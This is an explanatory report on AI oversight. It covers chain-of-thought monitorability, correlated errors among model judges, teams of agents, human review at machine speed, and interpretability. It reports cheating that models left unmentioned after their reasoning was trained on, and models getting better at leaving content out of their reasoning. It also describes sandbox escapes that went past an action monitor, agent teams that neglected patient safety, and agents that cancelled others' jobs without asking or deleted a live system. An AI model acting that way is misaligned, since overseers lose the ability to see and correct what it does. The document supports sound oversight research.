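The limit on depth comes from the transformer's design, which developers have a reason to change. One network that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 152,000, so a token carries at most about 17 bits. The vector behind that choice is a list of 2,048 numbers, which takes up about 33,000 bits at 16 bits each, so writing down only the token discards nearly all of it.

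A network could instead pass the vector on. Coconut, a model that Shibo Hao and colleagues built in 2024, feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input. A 100-layer model that did this a thousand times would take about 100,000 steps in sequence without writing a word. If a model could also store such vectors between conversations and keep working on them, Brown-Cohen and colleagues could not put an upper limit on its opaque depth. People couldn't simply read the vectors, though researchers might still learn to translate them.

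A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It sends its vectors through the same layers several times before choosing each token. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), The Information has reported that Astra works this way. In response to concerns about Astra's design, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, any looping has added far less depth than a design like Coconut's could, and much of Astra's progress since GPT-4 would come from better use of each step.

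Some unusual designs remain fairly readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and then revises the whole draft repeatedly. Each draft is text, so people can read it between revisions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that later models trained differently may not. The drafts also may not show how the model got from one to the next.

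*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which outputs count as readable. The model must have learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, such as prose or computer code. Developers must not have added new symbols that have no meaning people can understand, or changed the model so that it treats the text as an encoding of some other kind of data. Under this rule, the opaque serial depth of models with public weights has grown slowly, mostly following their number of layers.

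Developers can work out this number before they train a model, when it is still easy to choose another design. But ordinary training can make a chain of thought harder to understand without changing the depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to report the depth alongside direct tests of monitoring.

### OpenAI's declining confidence

OpenAI has bet more heavily on reading chains of thought than on any other way of checking its alignment methods. Its reasoning models learn from whether their answers are good, and the company tries not to reward or punish what they write on the way. A model then gains nothing in training by hiding a bad intention in its chain of thought. In September 2026, however, Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (CoT is short for chain of thought). He gave three reasons:

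1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, has made models much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning.

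The second reason is a recent change in how well models control their chains of thought. In March, OpenAI published a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By December, AISI had found that newer models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, 凤凰网科技 reports. The newer models still had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI had no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

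Some of the evidence for the third reason comes from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average error, where the error is the same −log p used in training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing, and that some design changes have the same effect. This is awkward for oversight because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, although it calls its measures imperfect.

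Astra's system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could read it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

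### Can developers keep the reasoning readable?

The most common advice is to avoid training on the chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run, Google gave the training process access to the model's thoughts and let it reward them. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in its tasks, and the share of cases in which it did so without mentioning it rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without that access, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

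Developers can break this rule by mistake. OpenAI did, and concluded that the effects were probably small. A reviewer for Redwood Research said in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. The rule also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that supervising a model's reasoning might make the model safer, which could turn out to be worth some loss of readability.

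Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train on the chain of thought by rewarding it for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about what the model will do. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the text carries one bit of information about the answer when the reasoning always makes clear which it will be, and none when the reasoning is unrelated to the answer. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitoring in three test models after earlier training had made their chains of thought less useful. But it can't force a model to write down steps it doesn't need to write, so it answers Pachocki's second reason better than his third.

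For the third, developers can at least measure, before each release, how well a model reasons without writing. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written reasoning. A general time horizon is not enough for a safety decision, because Astra's ranged from seconds to hours depending on the task. A company that wants to argue that a model would have to write down a plan for sabotage should test how much of that kind of planning the model can do without writing.

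Overseers can also monitor a model's actions, but models are getting better at avoiding detection that way too. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

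Pachocki hopes to combine the written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. Such a monitor could in principle detect a plan that the model never wrote down, if researchers can train it to recognize one.

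## What changes when the minds being overseen are fast and can be copied?

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning or internal activity usually examines one task at a time. A popular model may be working on thousands of tasks at once, each moving faster than a person can read. Most checks on human workers assume that there are fewer tasks, that they move more slowly, and that two workers are two different people.

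### One file, many workers

A model's weights are a file, which a developer can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for learning that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Brains learn this way. Digital computers use extra energy to follow the same instructions in exactly the same way, so a model's knowledge can outlast any machine it runs on.

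Copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose 1,000 copies each read 1,000 different passages and compute a gradient descent step from them. The average of those 1,000 steps is exactly the step for all million passages. If every copy adjusts its weights by that average, they all learn from the full million and remain identical. Hinton told the BBC in 2023 that it was like having 10,000 people who all knew a thing as soon as one of them learned it. The method only works if the copies have the same weights at the start of each step. Averaging two networks that began from different random weights usually produces a useless network, because weights in the same position have different functions in each.

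A developer can also save a model's weights and the text it is working on, then restart from that point any number of times.

Today's systems are constantly copied and often restarted. Pooling what copies learn is standard during training, and some phone keyboards have learned from their users in a similar way for years. But the copies of a chatbot that talk to customers mostly have fixed weights. If one copy finds a software bug, the others can't use that discovery unless it leaves a note they can read. The developer may later train a new version on records of the work. For now, Hinton's comparison describes training better than work. Working agents cooperate through text instead. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that coding tools already include teams of agents that message one another and share a task list, and that OpenAI used many agents together for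 its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Speed and copying also help overseers. A tester can run a model from the same saved state 100,000 times, whereas nobody can make an accountant forget an audit and do it again. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 trials has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while 100,000 trials should turn up about ten cases. At that rate, if customers give the model a hundred million tasks a day after release, it will do the dangerous thing about 10,000 times a day.

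Identical workers also tend to make identical choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to send to either of two servers. In every round, server A could process six jobs and server B two. When agents running a small OpenAI model could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten whose jobs A rejected then all switched to B, and the eight whose jobs B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. With some other models, giving each agent a different number, without explaining what it was for, spread the requests out and got more jobs done.

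### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Journals send a paper to more than one referee because the second is likely to notice some faults the first missed. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system to identify a person in a crowd by their face generally may not act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of faults. If they err independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses are faults that none of the three can see. The panel misses all of these, which make up 5% of all faults. The reviewers' separate lapses add only about 0.01%, so the panel misses about 5% in total, 50 times as many as before. The third reviewer hardly helps, since two would have missed about 5.3%. A hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would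 still miss 5%.

Copies of one model are an obvious case of reviewers with a shared blind spot. To find out how far different models have the same problem, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are right. The measure is

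similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, if two models each get 90% of four-option questions right, they should both be right on 81% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, for a total of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is 0.067/0.187, or about 0.36. The full version uses the probability that a model gives to each option, instead of only its top choice.

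Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether the written answers of 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects real quality, because a good model resembles a good judge, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a larger Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). A company therefore can't ensure fair judging merely by choosing a judge that isn't one of the models being compared.

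Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and they did not establish what causes it. All the similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with three wrong options per question, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers judged independently, only about 0.3% of applicants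 would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, so applying to other employers gave these applicants no useful second opinion.

Statisticians can express this loss as a number of independent judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, together they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/4.1, or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested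 newer models on choosing the better of two answers, with similar results.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five weaker open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

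People's judgments are not independent either. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence task, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so any convention that models share and people don't would count as a shared error. But on another set of questions, with answers settled in advance, the nine models were still worth only about two independent judges. The assumption that reviewers judge independently is therefore considerably less accurate for language models than for people.

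The natural reply is to choose reviewers from different model families. This helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two reviewers who miss shares p₁ and p₂ of faults:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of tests, detectors trained on the internal activity of two models judged whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between the detectors' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two reviewers who each miss 10% of false claims, that would lower the share both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the tests, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of detector but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each reviewer's accuracy matters about as much as how different the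 reviewers are. A judge with a very different design may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

Weaker models add independence, as the table shows, but also mistakes. By majority vote, the panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of three. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share before relying on their votes.

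Some errors that models share can be detected without trusted answers. Gorbett and colleagues put opposite claims to each model separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Better models contradict themselves less, so the check will probably find a smaller share of their errors.

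### Do teams of copies behave like people?

Experiments suggest that a team of copies behaves differently from a single copy and acquires some of the failings of a human office. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. In each task, acting unethically could bring better business results. On average, the teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. Single agents sometimes refused a consulting job, but when one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Refusals explained only part of the ethical gap between teams and single agents. When Shen and colleagues excluded them, about 78% of the gap remained for Claude Opus 4.1.

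*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Both targets couldn't be met, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% brings the average to $1,445. The agents had to choose between saving more patients and staying within the cost limit.

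Teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, wrote programs that caught a smaller share of cases than those written by a single agent running the same model, by 59 percentage points on average. Each programmer wrote one part of the program. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across the five models in the study, differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

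Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, people heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the call ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The cause may be different in AI agents. Developers train them to keep to their instructions, and a programmer agent that stays within its own module is doing what its manager asked.

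The best remedy, also familiar from human organisations, was for the manager to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

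Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour from transcripts, so the classifier may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The explanation was also less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task, at three percentage points. An overseer who has tested a model alone, or in one kind of team, still doesn't know how it will behave in another kind of team.

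Agents that work for different people have related problems. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, researchers each had an agent to run their jobs, and all the agents shared a computing budget that was too small for everybody. When the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over all the scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%. Adding a leader improved the results of Claude teams of every size. About four to seven times per run, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking, which Opus 5 agents never did.

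Experience managing people is therefore somewhat useful for managing AI agents. But appointing a leader only helps with problems that some member of the team could notice but nobody takes on. If every copy overlooks a fault, the leader will too, because it has the same weights.

### Can people approve work at machine speed?

A chip's circuits are millions of times faster than neurons, but a language model needs so many calculations for each word that the difference in working speed is much smaller. A model that writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words, per second, which is ordinary for current systems, writes about 19 times as fast as an adult reads. Keeping up with a thousand copies would take about 19,000 readers.

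Approving actions is no easier. If an agent takes an action every five seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, keeping up with that agent takes six reviewers. With only one reviewer, the agent spends six-sevenths of its time waiting, which gives its owner a strong reason to drop the approval step. A thousand agents would need 6,000 reviewers, or 60 if only one action in a hundred needed approval. The owner would then have to decide which actions need approval, and would usually have to use an automatic filter to do it.

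Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Signals in the Noise*, based on 14 expert interviews and earlier research, that as agents prove useful, people check their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They also describe a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services, where a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed badly configured access permissions rather than the agent. If Amazon was right, limiting the agent's access beforehand would have prevented the outage without anyone watching the agent.

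Fast software caused this kind of trouble long before language models. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made those servers send unintended orders too. Staff had the authority to intervene, but they had no time to work out what was wrong.

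Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used to choose whom to hire or to mark exams, while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also point out that many agents won't count as high-risk.

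The article calls for oversight that suits the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and doesn't require a person to approve every action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which people study results collected over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can cope with a fast system, but it can only prevent future harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A reviewer who has two seconds to approve each action is in that position.

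Engineers can at least make models quick to stop. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than searching for the right machine to switch off, though in 35 seconds a model writing 100 tokens per second would produce 3,500 more, and a thousand copies would produce 3.5 million. But if staff take ten minutes to notice a problem and give the order, the halt accounts for only about 6% of the total delay, and making it instantaneous would hardly matter. Stopping a model also doesn't recall an email or restore a deleted database, and OpenAI can't use its system to stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

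### Sampling and automatic limits

An overseer who can't read everything can read a random sample. If a share f of a model's actions are faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault among n randomly chosen actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If one action in a thousand is faulty, a sample of 3,000 gives a 95% chance. The sample size needed is nearly the same whether the model took a million actions or a billion, so a small team can keep up with a very large number of agents. Copying also makes sampling more informative. Copies with the same weights and instructions are likely to go wrong in the same ways, so an auditor who checks one copy learns more about the others than an auditor who checks one employee learns about a colleague.

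Sampling works well for faults that are common and can be corrected later. It is a poor defence against a single disastrous action, which the sample will almost certainly miss and which can't be undone even if it is found. Reviewers must also be able to recognise a fault, so shared blind spots are as much of a problem here as in any other review.

Actions that can't be undone have to be checked beforehand, and the check has to be automatic to keep up with fast AI agents. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges will suspend trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls by 7%. The pause starts without anyone having to work out why prices are falling, and gives people time to find out. An AI company can similarly cap what agents may spend, withhold permission to delete live systems, or hold outgoing payments for an hour. Paliskara and colleagues found that it helped in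 some settings when the software made each agent read the other agents' messages before committing to an action.

Limits set in advance on what an AI agent may do have to cover all its copies together. A cap of $100 per agent still lets a thousand agents spend $100,000, and a limit on how many files one agent may delete does little if another agent can continue the job. The limits also depend on what their designers thought might go wrong. A spending cap would have stopped Knight Capital's trading software early, and the need for one was foreseeable because trading losses are a well-known risk. Limits are harder to set for an ability that no person has, because people may not know which actions it would make dangerous.

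## Can people understand what an AI knows?

People could set better limits on an AI system if they understood what it knows. There is good evidence that AI systems have ideas that nobody had thought of but that experts can follow once they see them written down. There is a little evidence of ideas that take effort to learn, which people may pick up more easily from examples than from an explanation. A model might also make distinctions that match no human concept, so that no teaching would help, but so far the support for this is mostly arguments rather than evidence.

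### Proofs that experts can follow

In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about low-degree polynomials, a fairly simple kind of formula, that take many yes-or-no inputs and give an output between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the output varies noticeably, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. If this is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

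An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. The system came from the startup Physical Superintelligence, ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on its third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

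Proofs are easier to understand than most things AI systems make, because they must use definitions that mathematicians share and each step must follow from earlier ones. A model can't produce a proof that depends on an idea it can't express in those terms. Even experts who understand a proof don't know what happened inside the network that found it.

Understanding takes time as well, and AI can write papers faster than people can study them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of an author explaining each paper and limits each author to five submissions. The committee for its 2027 meeting says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In November, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years.

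The committee worries that authors have not understood their own papers, but other people might still be able to. If an overseer has to decide within a week, though, a proof that takes a month to understand is no more useful than one nobody can understand.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides a better test of ideas that take effort to learn. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero to play chess without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

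AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and one it rated clearly worse. At each move t, the network's activations form a list of numbers, z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for the worse one. The researchers then looked for another list, v, made up mostly of zeros, such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t,

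where the dot again means multiplying matching numbers and adding up. If a plan works by increasing something, such as control of the board, v should measure that thing. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. At no point did anyone have to say what v meant.

Many lists found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. They then tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This student chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on the rest. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed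 97.6% of the concepts.

To check for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity in each set. They kept a concept only if, however many patterns they used, AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' did. That removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. The test can't distinguish an idea people lack from one they know but seldom get to play.

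The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
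|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They accept that puzzles vary in difficulty and that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this, but the study had none.

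In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so this seemingly wasteful detour let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

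Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the players found AlphaZero's way of combining them new, and one of them called part of a plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues also struggled to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common. The grandmaster may therefore have learned something from examples that nobody had put into words, much as people learn to recognise a face.

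The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because its filters kept only ideas that a weaker program could learn from examples. And few overseers will be as expert in their field as these players are in chess.

A study of another chess program, a transformer, suggests that human concepts explain some parts of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the program's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the program's strength. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That is possible, but those layers may instead be dropping information no longer needed to choose a move.

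### Distinctions with no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may represent and use distinctions that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. They call these distinctions xeno-representations. The concept of a mermaid is strange but would not qualify, because anyone who knows about women and fish can understand it.

They offer a hypothetical example that comes closer. In it, the same internal pattern in a model responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes a computer program's result. People can see that all of these upset an expectation, but the model might be tracking something more exact that "upset expectation" only roughly describes.

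Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show that such distinctions could exist. They treat every set of a network's possible internal states as a property, which the states in the set have and the others lack. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so we could in principle list them all, shortest first. But Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that no list can include every subset of an infinite set, so if there are infinitely many states, some properties have no description.

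A real network stores numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties. We could describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list might be far too long to use. A tiny component with 20 units, each either on or off, has about a million states and therefore 2 to the power of about a million properties. A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from 100 symbols, allows only about 2 to the power of 20,000 different pages, so almost every property of these 20 units would take about 50 pages to describe.

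The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to 20 neurons in a brain or 20 light switches. Most of the properties it counts are arbitrary ways of sorting states, which would be no more useful to a network than to a person. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the count doesn't show whether a trained model uses any property beyond human concepts, and they call this an empirical question.

The infinite version has another problem. A trained network's weights and code completely describe the calculation behind any distinction it makes, and that description is finite, even if it is billions of numbers long. An overseer needs to know whether there is a much shorter description that a person could use. Even requiring a short description may be too strict, since people have many concepts they can't describe, as the grandmasters perhaps did after their lessons.

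Learning from human text should give language models many familiar concepts, but training AI agents to work together could weaken that influence. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela in which agents started out communicating in a human language. When further training rewarded only success at a shared task, the agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents could invent codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. These results are evidence that training can make communication opaque, but they are weaker evidence of alien concepts, because an unreadable code can still express familiar concepts.

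### Methods that need human labels

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Pachocki compares it to neuroscience because in both fields researchers can find small mechanisms without being able to fully describe how the whole system behaves. The mechanisms found in neural networks mostly correspond to familiar concepts, such as places, refusal or flattery. Pierucci and colleagues think this is partly because most methods start from a familiar concept and search for it.

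Probes, concept vectors and persona vectors can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a label from a network's activations. To build one for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, record the activations z for each, and find weights w that make w·z high for the true ones and low for the false ones. A concept vector similarly separates activations for examples of a concept from activations for other examples. A persona vector does this for a character trait. Researchers start with a written description of the trait, get the model to produce text that shows it and text that doesn't, and extract the difference in activations.

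Sparse autoencoders don't need labels during training. They learn a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximate each activation as

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are zero. Training rewards an accurate approximation that uses few directions. A person or another model then looks at the texts in which a direction is most active and gives it a name.

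Researchers therefore bring human concepts back in when they name the directions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers judge a name by how well it predicts when the direction is active. If a direction responds to long sentences, for instance, the name "legal writing" might predict its activity quite well and still be wrong. The directions may not be the network's natural units either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that certain individual neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as a learned dictionary does.

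Sparse autoencoders also miss some of the model's activity, and how much they miss depends on the measure. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) calculates the explained share as 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared activation. In ten layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error, because a few tokens have activations ten to a hundred times larger than the rest. The study excludes these tokens from the share it reports. A single percentage that includes them can make an autoencoder look much better or worse than it is on ordinary text.

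### Translating activations into English

Natural-language autoencoders replace the dictionary with English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards them for making ĥ close to h. With h̄ as the average activation, the explained share is

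1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²)/(average of |h − h̄|²).

Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. For three Claude models, the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, leaving 20–40% of the variation unexplained.

That remainder may include noise, details that don't fit into a short text, and errors that better training would remove, so we can't treat it as the share of a model's thinking that is alien. Each system also reads only one layer, so the score doesn't cover other layers.

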